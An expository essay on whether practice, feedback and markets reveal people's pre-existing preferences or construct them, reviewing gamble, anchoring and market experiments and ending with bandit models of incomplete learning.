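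These results fit the idea that practice removes errors, but agreement also fell as the gap between two rounds grew, even after Spicer and colleagues allowed for which rounds they were comparing. A stable preference with shrinking errors cannot produce this pattern, as the customer's four visits show. Spicer and colleagues suggest that practice may have reduced the errors while the person's way of deciding slowly drifted. If so, practice brought people's choices closer to a preference that was itself changing.

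### Where the choices went

Someone who makes fewer mistakes should get better at choosing what she wants, so Spicer and colleagues checked whether participants' choices came closer to following any of several simple rules.

One was to maximise expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. Take a choice between these two gambles, which resemble those in the first experiment:

| Gamble | Lose £1 | Win £1 | Win £3 | Expected value |
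|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1/8 | 6/8 | 1/8 | £1.00 |
| Bold | 3/8 | 1/8 | 4/8 | £1.25 |

Maximising expected value means taking the bold gamble. The safety rule is to pick the gamble with the smallest chance of the worst outcome, which means taking the cautious one without looking at the other two columns. In the first experiment, the share of choices that maximised expected value fell by 1.7 percentage points per round, while the share that followed the safety rule rose by 2.2 points. About 78% of participants moved towards the safety rule.

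In the second experiment, choices did not move reliably towards or away from expected value. People did not follow the safety rule from the first experiment more often over time either, but they did increasingly follow a related rule of taking the gamble whose worst outcome is less bad. The share of choices that followed this rule rose by only 0.3 points per round, or a little over three points from the first round to the twelfth. To reconcile the two results, Spicer and colleagues suggest that people may compare the worst outcomes first and turn to their probabilities only if the outcomes are equal, as they always were in the first experiment. They call this speculative, and some caution is warranted because they compared six rules in one experiment and eleven in the other and had not preregistered the analysis.

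They also tested expected utility, using a formula that allows for each person's attitude to risk. In both experiments it matched more choices than any other rule they considered. But they found no reliable change in how well it matched people's choices, so a shift towards expected utility does not seem to explain why people became more consistent.

### Consistent with what?

Dohmen and Gerasimou seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They used their lottery experiment to test whether people learn to maximise utility by repetition alone, giving them the same menus in five rounds without feedback. The figures here come from the revised paper, *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2025).

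They first tested, round by round, whether a strict ranking of the lotteries could explain each person's choices. It could for 57.5% of participants in the last round, nearly twice as many as in the first. The choices of 40% also fitted expected utility theory, again nearly twice as many as in the first round. Participants also decided faster.

Someone who picked at random would pass the ranking test less than 0.8% of the time. The seven lotteries were offered in menus of nine pairs, four sets of three and two sets of four. These menus allow 2⁹ × 3⁴ × 4² = 663,552 combinations of picks. Only 5,040 strict rankings of the lotteries are possible, and each produces one combination.

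To pass the expected-utility test, participants had to meet three further conditions. They had to take any lottery that was plainly better than the alternative. Their attitude to risk had to be stable, so that someone who took the less spread-out lottery in one comparison did so in similar ones. The last condition, called independence, required anyone who preferred lottery p to lottery q to also prefer a mixture of p and another lottery, r, to a mixture of q and r in the same proportions.

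A single round cannot reveal ties because each menu produces only one pick, so Dohmen and Gerasimou looked for indifference by analysing all five rounds together. They counted a reversal as a tie only if the tie fit the rest of the participant's choices. Suppose a customer switches between soup and curry but always takes soup over salad. If soup and curry tie, she must always take curry over salad too. If she chooses salad over curry even once, no ranking fits her choices, with or without ties.

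This restriction makes indifference a testable explanation, although five repetitions are not many. An indifferent customer who tosses a coin each time will pick the same dish on all five occasions with probability 1/16, and the indifference will then go undetected.

In the last round, 57.5% of participants passed, while about a quarter kept to one ranking throughout. So at least about a third ended up making orderly choices without having followed a single ranking in every round. They may have had their final ranking from the start and kept making mistakes, or they may equally have worked it out along the way.

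Participants could also avoid choosing from a menu, at a small expected cost. They seldom did so, mostly when the menu was hard, and they did it about as often late in the experiment as early on. If they had been discovering their preferences through practice, they might have avoided choices more at first and less later. This is only weak evidence against discovery, because there was little avoidance to begin with.

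### Why both results can be right

Dohmen and Gerasimou tested whether choices were consistent with each other, whereas Spicer and colleagues tested which rule the choices followed. Suppose a customer always orders the dish that comes first in the alphabet. She takes curry over salad, salad over soup and curry over soup. Her choices are transitive, and a strict ranking explains them on every menu. But the ranking is alphabetical, so it doesn't show how much she enjoys each dish.

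Anyone who follows a rule that scores each option and picks the highest will also pass the ranking test, provided that no two scores tie. This is because the scores form a ranking. If practice leads people to apply such a rule of thumb more strictly, they will look more and more like utility maximisers.

The safety rule from Spicer and colleagues' first experiment can even produce choices that look like expected utility maximization. The two gambles in each pair had the same three possible outcomes, drawn from −£1, £1, £3 and £5, with probabilities in eighths. Suppose someone assigns utilities of 0, 1, 1.1 and 1.11 to the four amounts. She prefers more money to less, but cares far more about avoiding the worst outcome than about reaching the best.

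In a pair with outcomes of −£1, £1 and £3, the safer gamble has at least a 1/8 lower chance of losing £1, because the probabilities come in eighths. This adds at least 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 to its expected utility. The other gamble can make up at most 0.1, the difference between the utilities of £1 and £3, so she always takes the safer gamble. With outcomes of £1, £3 and £5, the corresponding figures are 0.0125 and 0.01, so she again takes the safer gamble. Her choices match the safety rule exactly, even though she is maximising expected utility.

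Spicer and colleagues' formula does not allow for utilities of this shape. It raises each amount to a power, which makes utility flatten out more gradually. People could therefore have moved towards expected utility without moving towards the specific version that Spicer and colleagues tested. This is only a possible way to reconcile the two experiments, because they used different people and different lotteries.

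It remains unclear whether the safety rule is a preference or a shortcut. Spicer and colleagues mention that people may adopt simple rules to save effort, or may have favoured these rules all along and got better at carrying them out. Raising the top prize from £5 to £500 could help to separate the two explanations. A participant who was really that cautious would see the £500 and still decline the risk. If she had instead stopped reading the top prize, she would have become consistent without discovering what she wanted. She would also carry on as before, but might be annoyed when someone pointed out the £500.

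### Are people just remembering their answers?

Participants may instead remember their last choice and repeat it. Agreement would then rise with practice even if nobody had a preference. Memory could also explain why agreement is higher between nearby rounds than between distant ones.

Spicer and colleagues' second experiment counts against recall as the main explanation, though with only 28 participants it should not settle the matter. Remembering 72 answers overnight is hard, so if recall were responsible, agreement should drop sharply between sessions on different days. They found no such drop beyond the effect of the number of rounds in between, and their statistical comparison favoured no drop by about 125 to 1.

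Recall alone can't explain the rise to 57.5% in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, though it is a more natural suspicion there because the experiment lasted only a single session. A participant who chose in a circle in the first round and then copied her answers would choose in the same circle in the last round. Copying makes rounds resemble each other, but it doesn't make the choices within a round consistent, so people must have changed some of their answers for the figure to rise.

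Participants could remember a rule without remembering their answers. Someone who decides on Monday to avoid the worst outcome can forget every gamble by Wednesday and still choose the same way. Neither experiment rules this out, and it would explain both the agreement across days and the growing order within rounds. It would also mean that part of the stability came from a rule participants adopted during the experiment.

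### What feedback adds

Plott thought that people need feedback as well as repetition, so experiments without it may not give his hypothesis a fair chance. Several researchers have tested feedback on the Allais paradox, one of the best-known violations of expected utility. Here is a version of it:

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Original | £30 for certain | 80% chance of £40 |
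| Scaled down | 25% chance of £30 | 20% chance of £40 |

Many people take the certain £30 in the first row and the chance of £40 in the second. Expected utility theory rules out this combination. If the utility of nothing is zero, taking the certain £30 means that u(£30) > 0.8 × u(£40). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(£30) > 0.2 × u(£40), so the same person should also take the safer option in the second row.

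In *Learning in the Allais Paradox* (2006), van de Kuilen and Wakker gave each participant fifteen choices of this kind, either with or without feedback (*Data Van de Kuilen & Wakker (2006)*). Choices converged to expected utility when people could learn from both thought and experience, and converged less when they could only think. They concluded that irrationalities such as the Allais paradox are less pronounced than many people believe, if genuine preferences are those people show after proper learning and with proper incentives.

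A later experiment with 62 participants examined a possible source of the paradox, the way people weight probabilities. Someone might give too much weight to an unlikely prize, treating a 10% chance as 20%, and too little to a likely one, treating a 90% chance as 75%. Moving from 90% to certainty then feels like a large gain, which makes a certain £30 unusually attractive. An expected-utility maximiser would weight each probability at its actual value. Participants' weights moved significantly closer to the actual probabilities when they made repeated choices and saw the result after each one, but not when they made the choices without seeing the results.

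This is the best support for Plott among the gamble experiments, since the change depended on feedback and went in the direction he would expect. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants moved towards expected utility without any feedback, but their experiment deliberately used less extreme prizes and probabilities than the original Allais paradox. People may be able to sort out moderate lotteries by thinking, but may need to see results before a near-certainty stops feeling so different from a certainty.

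If the participants already knew the odds, they learned nothing new about the lotteries from the feedback, but they may have learned what a 10% chance is like in practice, which would count as removing an error. A result can also influence the next choice directly, as when somebody who has just lost on a risky gamble turns to a safe one. Spicer and colleagues withheld feedback partly because earlier research had found that the outcomes of past gambles affect later decisions. Feedback will also have changed people's tastes if living through risk makes them more comfortable with it.

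Caferra and colleagues gave 97 economics students a more hands-on kind of experience. The students made a risky choice, rolled a die for 24 unpaid practice rounds, and chose again. In half of the rounds, everyone practised with the same gambles, and in the other half, students picked their own. On three of the four measures of attitudes to risk, choices did not shift systematically after practice. On the fourth, they shifted slightly towards riskier gambles, at the edge of statistical significance.

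The average could have stayed stable even if many students discovered through practice that they liked risk more, or less, than they had thought. But individual changes could also have been ordinary noise, because all of the students did the practice rounds and there was no comparison group that answered twice without them. Students who made mistakes in recording their results also tended to become more cautious on the two more complicated measures, so confusion about the task seems to have contributed to the change in their choices.

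Other results are less favourable to the hypothesis. *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* reports an experiment in which people could learn about initially uncertain odds. The experiment found no decrease in violations of expected utility theory as the uncertainty fell. Sugden recalls that in a series of tests he ran with Cubitt, Loomes and Starmer around the turn of the century, violations often persisted after repeated experience with real incentives. He has also questioned whether repeated markets generally reveal preferences free of such anomalies.

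Ferreira and Gravel call the evidence mixed, which seems fair. Even specialists disagree on how to classify the results. Ferreira and Gravel list the 2001 paper by Cubitt and colleagues among those in which choices converge towards rationality, but Sugden, one of its authors, cites it for violations that persisted.

### From late choices to earlier preferences

The gamble experiments give good evidence that practice often makes people's choices more consistent. This is a weaker claim than Plott's because it leaves open whether the preferences existed beforehand. In the two large experiments without feedback, people may have worked out a rule as they went along. Even if everyone had a true preference from the start, stable choices would not show that practice had uncovered it. In Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig's model (*A Theory of Preference Discovery*, 2025), choices eventually stabilise,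 but not necessarily at the true preferences.

The hypothesis is very difficult to test unless its defenders say in advance how much practice is enough. Otherwise, they can always say that people who still violate expected utility need more practice, which may be true in a given case. Some economists also argue that the decisions that matter most for economics are those in which people can correct themselves. This is plausible for choosing lunch and for professional trading, but much less so for choosing a pension or buying a house, which most people do only a few times.

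Sugden reports that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman complained in 1996 that Plott assumed people were rational underneath and used psychology only to explain their failures to act rationally. Kahneman compared this to a theory of vision that explained illusions but took accurate sight for granted. A good theory of vision explains both with the same mechanism. For example, people use blur as a cue to distance, which helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day but makes them overestimate distances in fog.

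The objection applies well to the gamble experiments. If someone avoids the worst outcome because it is easy to spot, this explains both why her late choices are consistent and why they ignore expected value. An account that treats the consistency as her real preference emerging, and uses psychology only to explain the departures from expected value, would miss this shared cause. However, the objection does not refute Plott's hypothesis. People could have stable preferences before practice even if it takes psychology to explain how they act on them.

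Kahneman had once taken a position close to Plott's. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, he and Amos Tversky wrote that people normally correct such anomalies when they notice them. Sugden points out that they offered no evidence for this claim, which he suspects was a tactical concession to their critics.

In 2015, Kahneman gave Sugden a more qualified view by email. He thought that people who give conflicting answers to two versions of a question sometimes know which answer is truer to them. His example was a pair of questions about whether to buy a theatre ticket after losing either the original ticket or the same amount in cash. People who answered the lost-ticket question first often said they would not buy another, but then said they would buy one after losing the cash. Those who answered the lost-cash question first said they would buy a ticket, and gave the same answer for the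 lost ticket. Kahneman inferred from this pattern, which he had observed only informally, that people regard the answer about cash as closer to what they really want.

Kahneman did not think that practice always uncovers an existing preference. Some people chose differently between the same two public health programmes depending on whether the question described lives saved or lives lost. When they saw this, neither answer seemed to them the true one, and Kahneman described them as dumbfounded. More practice might have taught them to answer consistently, but by his account they had no underlying preference to uncover.

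## Stable choices that start from an arbitrary answer

If the people Kahneman described as dumbfounded had settled on one answer and kept to it, psychologists would call that answer a constructed preference, meaning one that a person forms while answering. Those who think preferences are constructed and those who think they are discovered can agree that late choices are stable, but they disagree about why.

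Suppose the lunch counter has no prices in its first week, and the owner asks customers the most they would pay for soup and for curry. Before that, he asks each customer whether she would pay the number on her queue ticket, in pounds, for soup. A customer with ticket 4 says yes, then gives limits of £5 for soup and £6 for curry. A customer with ticket 12 says no, then gives limits of £10 and £12. Both repeat their figures every day for a month, and both value curry at a fifth more than soup. To an observer who saw only one customer's answers, they would look like a settled preference, with no reason to suspect that the ticket number had influenced them.

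We would expect stable late choices whether they came from an existing preference or from an arbitrary first answer, so stability alone is not evidence that the preference came first.

A better test is to give people different starting points at random and see whether they end at the same answer. Let b₀ be a person's first valuation and v the value she would discover with enough practice. If each trial removes a fraction k of the remaining error, her valuation after n more trials is

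bₙ = v + (1 − k)ⁿ(b₀ − v).

If people are discovering v, an initial gap between two large random groups should shrink to (1 − k)ⁿ of its size after n more trials, because the groups have about the same average v. With k = 0.2, a gap of 20 cents falls to about 3 cents after eight more trials. If people instead base their later answers on their first, the gap remains. A lasting gap therefore counts against discovery unless learning is very slow. With k = 0.02, about 17 of the 20 cents would remain after the same eight trials. Convergence is harder to interpret, because both groups might be moving towards something else they share, such as a posted price.

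### Social security numbers and keyboards

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products. They asked each student whether she would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then asked for the most she would pay. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because some would really buy a product. A buyer paid a randomly drawn price if it was below her stated maximum, so overstating or understating the maximum could only hurt her.

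The number, which psychologists call an anchor, had a large effect on students' maximum prices. The table shows the average for students whose digits were in the lowest and highest fifths.

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
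| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The students agreed far better on which product was worth more. Over 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Yet students with low numbers would pay less for the rare wine than students with high numbers would for the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that a person's valuations are sensibly ordered but their overall level is arbitrary.

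"Coherent Arbitrariness" explains how stable choices can start from an arbitrary answer by supposing that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. If a student's range for an average wine is $5 to $30, she has no settled answer to whether she would pay $25. Suppose she says yes. That answer now serves as a precedent, and she will value a rare wine at more than $25 because it is better. Someone who remembers all her past choices and accepts transitivity could keep choosing this way without ever contradicting herself.

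### Nine trials with an unpleasant noise

A student may never have thought about what a trackball is worth to her, so Ariely and colleagues also used an experience that people could sample first. They played a 30-second high-pitched noise to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked a second group the same about 50 cents, and didn't ask a third group. Everyone then stated, nine times, the smallest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. If a randomly drawn price was higher than the payment they had asked for, they heard the noise and were paid the drawn price.

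People who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents. All groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and by similar ratios. The amounts they asked for fell between the first three trials and the next three, but the groups did not converge significantly over the nine trials. The experiment could have missed slow learning, but with k = 0.2 most of the gap would have closed.

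In a version with stakes and durations ten times as large, the order of the noises mattered too. Half of the 90 participants started with the shortest noise and half with the longest.

| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

The valuations in both rows rise with duration, as they should. But the two groups' first valuations were fairly close, even though one group's first noise was six times as long as the other's, and each group then adjusted up or down from its first valuation.

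Participants might have taken the anchor as a hint about a reasonable price. To check this, the researchers played 44 people three different noises, each with its own anchor. The anchors were 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order for half of the participants and in reverse for the rest. If the anchors were only hints, their order should not matter. But people who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents for the third noise, when their anchor was 10, while those who had started at 10 asked for 45, when their anchor was 90. This is good evidence that the first answer had a special influence, at least within a single session.

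The anchors had no detectable effect on some judgments. After the larger-stakes experiment, participants ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or spilling ice cream, and the anchor made no significant difference to its rank. It also made no significant difference when people chose between the noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise. But anchors can affect choices that don't involve money. When 59 people traded the noise against a drink of Gatorade and vinegar, those who first considered three minutes of noise would endure 162 seconds of it on average to avoid the drink, compared with 82 seconds for those who first considered one minute.

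So people may know which of two things they like better without knowing how much of one they would give up for the other. A customer can firmly prefer soup to curry and still be unsure what the soup is worth to her. This limits what the experiments show about how people rank dishes, but a preference ordering also has to cover choices that involve prices. Whether she buys the soup at £7 depends on whether she prefers the soup or the £7, and the ticket could change which she prefers.

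In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same researchers use three more studies to argue that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

### Later attempts to find the effect

Other researchers have mostly found much smaller effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports four experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, that used computer-generated random numbers as anchors. A correlation of 1 between anchors and valuations would mean that valuations rose with the anchor in a perfect straight line, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

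| Experiment | People analysed | Correlations with the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, buying goods | 55 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling goods | 79 | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying goods | 78 | close to 0 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling goods, less explanation | 79 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling lotteries | 108 | −0.08 to 0.08 |

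The anchor accounted for about 27% of the variation in keyboard valuations in the original experiment, but at most about 4% of the variation in valuations in the replications (these shares are the squared correlations). When people in the replications sold a keyboard, those with the highest anchors asked for $47 on average and those with the lowest asked for $39. This gap is much smaller than the one in the original experiment, where the averages were $56 and $16.

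The replications took place in a laboratory instead of a classroom, and some of the products had changed since the original experiment. The computer's numbers may also have seemed more obviously random than social security numbers. Fudenberg and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a third of participants thought an anchor based on their social security number was informative. But if such details explain the different results, the original effect is less general than it first appeared.

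In a replication of the noise experiment published in 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Tufano found no anchoring effect on the payment people would accept to drink an unpleasant liquid, and Alevy, Landry and List found none on what people would pay for peanuts or sports cards. Bergman and colleagues did find anchoring for six ordinary goods, though it was weaker than in the original study.

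*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found a moderate overall effect of anchoring, smaller than the early studies had reported. Anchors that were not random had larger effects, perhaps because people reasonably took them as information. Financial incentives made no discernible difference, which counts against the idea that people would ignore the anchor if they had money at stake.

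Anchoring therefore seems to be real, but its effect on valuations is usually much smaller than the business students' answers suggested. This fits a modest version of the range explanation. If a customer would never pay less than £5 or more than £7 for soup, an arbitrary number can affect which price she settles on within that range but cannot make her pay £12. The range would then be a preference she already had, and she would have constructed only the exact price.

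### Do bids follow values or prices?

Markets combine practice, incentives and feedback, so they should suit the discovery view well. People typically ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but this gap often shrinks in markets. It may shrink because traders learn to act on their underlying preferences, or because they adjust their preferences to the prices they see, which Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) call shaping. *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* reports an experiment they designed to separate these explanations.

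Suppose two customers each bid £4 for a lunch voucher with a market price of £5. On reflection, one would value it at £6 and the other at £3. If they are discovering their own values, the first customer's bids rise to £6 and the second's fall to £3. If the price is shaping their preferences, both bids move towards £5. Shaping can also close the gap between buyers' and sellers' valuations, because both may move towards the same price. The gap closing therefore does not show that people have discovered their own values.

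A market experiment by Ariely and colleagues fits shaping well. After considering an anchor of either 10 cents or a dollar, people in groups of six to eight bid the payment they would accept to hear the noise. The three lowest bidders heard it and received the fourth-lowest bid. Over nine rounds, bids became more alike within seven of the eight groups, but the groups with different anchors did not converge. For a minute of noise, the average bid was 67 cents with the low anchor and $2.11 with the high one. Someone who saw bids converge in a single market might have thought that the bidders were discovering what a minute of noise was worth.

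In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) separated the influence of price cues from that of market discipline, the pressure on traders to correct costly mistakes. They manipulated the prices people expected and let different markets generate different prices. Both affected individual valuations and the prices that emerged. This comes close to the test of different starting points, and the results count against the view that markets simply reveal existing preferences.

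Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones*, found strong evidence that people in repeated markets bid less after a bad outcome, but little sign that bids moved towards earlier market prices. They studied preference reversals, in which someone chooses a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but puts a higher price on the unlikely one. Moderate market experience eliminated this pattern, but with more experience the opposite pattern appeared.

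Lower bids after bad outcomes could produce both changes. Suppose someone values an 80% chance of £5 at £4 and a 20% chance of £20 at £6. The second gamble usually pays nothing, and each time that happens she lowers her bid for it by 50p. After five such outcomes, she bids £3.50, so her prices now rank the first gamble higher. This agrees with her choice if she preferred the first gamble all along, but creates a new contradiction if she preferred the second. In a group that contains both kinds of people, the usual anomaly can fade while its mirror image grows, even though nobody is trying to make prices and choices agree. An experimenter who stopped at the right moment would wrongly conclude that the market had made people rational.

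In *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept* (2009), Loomes and colleagues reexamined the question with controls for factors that earlier studies had neglected. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not become less common. A general process of preference discovery should have reduced both. The different results make more sense if each anomaly has its own cause and market experience affects some causes more than others.

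### What kind of experience helps

Even if people construct their preferences, some experiences may lead to more stable ones than others. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) argue that newcomers to a type of product construct their preferences, while experienced consumers rely on more settled ones. They gave 84 students one of four introductions to a set of annoying noises that varied in loudness, length and the points each earned. One group only read descriptions of the noises, a second also heard them, a third made easy choices between noises that differed only in points, and a fourth made hard choices that involved trade-offs.

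All the students then made 45 hard choices and rated the noises at the end. In the group that had only heard the noises, 35% of the first nine choices contradicted the final ratings, compared with 21% of the last nine. Contradictions also became less common among students who had read descriptions or made easy choices, but did not fall significantly among those who had started with hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely infer that the preferences of this last group had largely stabilised already. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, since the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the easy-choice and hard-choice groups. The clearest difference was that students who had started with easy choices felt surest of their preferences, although they were no more consistent.

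In another experiment, 39 students chose among microwave ovens twelve times. They became quicker and more confident, and the share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Their preferences don't seem very stable in either half, since each choice had three options and someone choosing at random would contradict a strict ranking about 67% of the time. The fall may not mean that their preferences were settling. The later choices were closer in time to the ratings, so they would have matched the ratings better even if the students' preferences had merely drifted.

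### Too little feedback, or too unfamiliar a good?

A defender of discovered preferences can reply that these experiments gave people little chance to discover their preferences. Few people have views about the price of a minute of noise, and nine trials are not many. Participants learned what the noise was like, but not when they had asked for too much. Someone who demanded 60 cents when 40 would have satisfied her often sat in silence and went unpaid. People with the high anchor had the most to correct, but they heard fewer than three of the nine noises on average, the fewest of any group.

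This part of the reply is somewhat convincing because it explains why a gap might survive nine trials even if people had a value to discover. But it does not explain why the first anchor outlasted later ones, or why valuations in Isoni and colleagues' markets followed prices that differed from one market to another. A price mostly reflects other people's bids, so as feedback it gives a person little information about her own value.

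The appeal to familiarity has better support. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that anchoring disappears for more familiar objects, including simple lotteries. However, their participants may have used arithmetic. The median prices were $50 for a 50% chance of $100, $25 for a 25% chance and $10 for a 10% chance, exactly the expected values. People who can calculate an answer don't need a stable preference to resist an anchor. An earlier experiment used a lottery whose expected value is harder to calculate, a 17% chance of $287 and an 83% chance of $18.50, and found a correlation of 0.45 with the anchor. That lottery was hypothetical, so the comparison is imperfect, but ease of calculation could explain the difference as well as familiarity does.

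The defender has a better case with familiar goods that people cannot price by arithmetic, such as peanuts. Someone who has bought lunch at the same counter for years probably has a fairly good idea of what soup is worth to her. She may have had that idea before her first visit or formed it from the prices she paid there. Her resistance to a new anchor is compatible with both histories. To tell them apart, we would need to compare customers who had spent those years at counters with different prices.

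## Learning by trying, and why it can stop too soon

A customer who eats at the same lunch counter for years learns only about the dishes she orders. Ines has ordered soup ever since the cook burned her first curry, and she could go a decade without learning that she would enjoy curry more. Her tastes don't change and she remembers every lunch, so she lacks only information. To get it, she has to order curry and give up a soup she knows she likes.

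Economists call this a trade-off between exploitation, taking what looks best now, and exploration, trying something to learn from it. They study it with bandit problems, named after "one-armed bandits", a nickname for slot machines. In these problems, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and sees a result only from the machine she plays.

### One known dish and one unknown dish

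Take a customer whose lunches either please her or don't. Soup pleases her half the time, and she knows this. Curry would please her 60% of the time, but she doesn't know that, and before her first taste she thinks every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. This starting belief is a uniform prior. After s good curries and f bad ones, Bayes' rule puts her expected chance of enjoying the next one at

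(s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

She looks only one meal ahead, orders the dish with the better chance today, and takes curry if the chances are equal. At the start, the formula gives curry a chance of one half, the same as soup, so she tries curry. That chance stays at one half or more as long as she has had at least as many good curries as bad ones. The first time the bad ones outnumber the good, she switches to soup. Eating soup teaches her nothing about curry, so she has the same reason to order soup the next day, and she never goes back to curry.

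Let h be the probability that she ever gives up curry. With probability 0.4, the first plate is bad and she stops at once. With probability 0.6, it is good, which puts the good curries one ahead. To give up after that, she has to lose this lead and then fall one behind. Each of those steps has the same probability, h, as falling one behind from the start. Therefore

h = 0.4 + 0.6h².

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. h cannot be 1, because good curries outnumber bad ones in the long run, so some customers never fall behind. That leaves h = 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

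Most of those who give up do so early: 40% have stopped after one visit, nearly half after three, and 63% after twenty.

Everyone's choices settle in this example. A third of customers order curry every day, and the rest eat curry for a while, then switch to soup for good. The soup eaters' picks, choice probabilities and beliefs have all stopped changing, yet they miss one pleasant lunch in ten. They reasoned correctly from what they had seen, but had no reason to look further because they cared only about the next meal. If they had broken the initial tie in favour of soup, none of them would have tried curry.

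### What patience changes

A customer who also cares about later lunches has a reason to order curry even when soup looks better today. If she likes it, she can have it for years, and if she doesn't, she can return to soup tomorrow. Let γ be her discount factor, the weight she gives the next lunch relative to today's. A γ of 0.75 means tomorrow's lunch counts three quarters as much as today's, and the one after that about 56% as much. The weight can also reflect the chance that she changes jobs and stops coming.

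The statistician John Gittins found the best policy for such a customer. He calculated a number for each option, now called its Gittins index, and showed that she should always take the option with the highest index. For curry, the index is

the largest value, over all rules for when to stop, of (expected discounted number of good curries before stopping) / (expected discounted number of curries before stopping).

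The index of curry is the success rate a fully known dish would need for her to be indifferent between that dish and starting on curry. Soup's index is its success rate, 0.5, because she has nothing more to learn about it. Curry's index is its expected success rate plus a bonus for what she may learn.

*Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces some values from Gittins's 1979 paper for a discount factor of 0.75. In these values, a uniform prior counts as one success and one failure, so they apply to the lunch counter as follows.

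| Good curries so far | Bad curries so far | Expected success rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The customer now has a positive reason to try curry first, however she breaks ties. But the index still falls below 0.5 after one bad plate, or after one good plate followed by two bad ones. Over these first few lunches, she gives up at the same points as the shortsighted customer, so nearly half of such customers still abandon curry by their third visit.

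More patience makes the bonus larger. In *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, Russo (2019) showed that when payoffs are normally distributed, the index approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about the option's average payoff as γ approaches 1. This quantile is the value that she thinks the true average falls below with probability γ. A very patient agent therefore judges each option by roughly the highest average it could plausibly have, which is higher for options she knows less about.

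Even so, no γ below 1 guarantees that she finds the better dish. Suppose a customer with γ = 0.99 has had n bad curries and no good ones. Her expected success rate is 1/(n + 2), so another curry lowers her expected enjoyment today by 1/2 − 1/(n + 2). To be generous, assume that this curry would reveal the dish's true success rate exactly. Her expected gain at each later lunch is then the average amount, under her beliefs, by which that rate exceeds 1/2, counting zero when it doesn't. This equals (1/2)ⁿ⁺²/(n + 2). Her later lunches have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ), which is 99.

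After four bad curries, the loss from trying another is 0.33 and the gain is 99 × (1/64)/6, or about 0.26, so she stops. She may well have stopped sooner, since she would learn much less from a real plate than from this imaginary one. The probability of four bad curries in a row is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so at least that share of very patient customers end up with the worse dish permanently.

Rothschild pointed out in 1974 that a monopolist who doesn't know the demand for its product, and learns about a price only by charging it, may settle on the wrong price even while following the best possible policy. Brezzi and Lai (2000) analysed a more general bandit problem in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*. Bose, Magdalinos and Makris (2021), in *Learning with endogenous information*, summarise that result as showing that discounting leads to incomplete learning, in which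 an agent stops trying options whose value it does not yet know.

Incomplete learning of this kind is consistent with rationality, at least by the agent's own standards, and she may expect to lose very little from it. Easley and Kiefer (1989) show in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* that some nearly optimal policy always lets the agent learn whatever the data could reveal, while other nearly optimal policies lead to quite different long-run outcomes. At the lunch counter, a customer could have soup for ten years and then occasionally try curry again. Those trials would eventually teach her the truth, and they are so distant that any loss from them matters very little to her today. But their benefits are just as distant, so she has almost no reason to plan them now.

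### Why some models end in full knowledge

Theorists disagree about where learning ends mainly because they make different assumptions. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, prove that under general conditions an agent's beliefs converge, though not necessarily to the truth. Whether complete learning is optimal depends on the case.

In *Learning, experimentation and the convergence of the discovered preferences*, Kapera (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about a consumer who is unsure of her own preferences and learns about them by trying different options. Under an assumption about her beliefs called learning monotonicity, her interim preferences, those she has at a given stage of learning, never fully converge to her real ones. She either stops experimenting or experiments only with options close to the best one she has found.

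This is stronger than the lunch counter result, where a third of customers keep eating curry and do learn its true success rate. But "fully" is a demanding standard. Someone who loves the third dish she tries on a menu of a hundred will probably never rank the other ninety-seven correctly, but this matters only if she would have preferred one of them.

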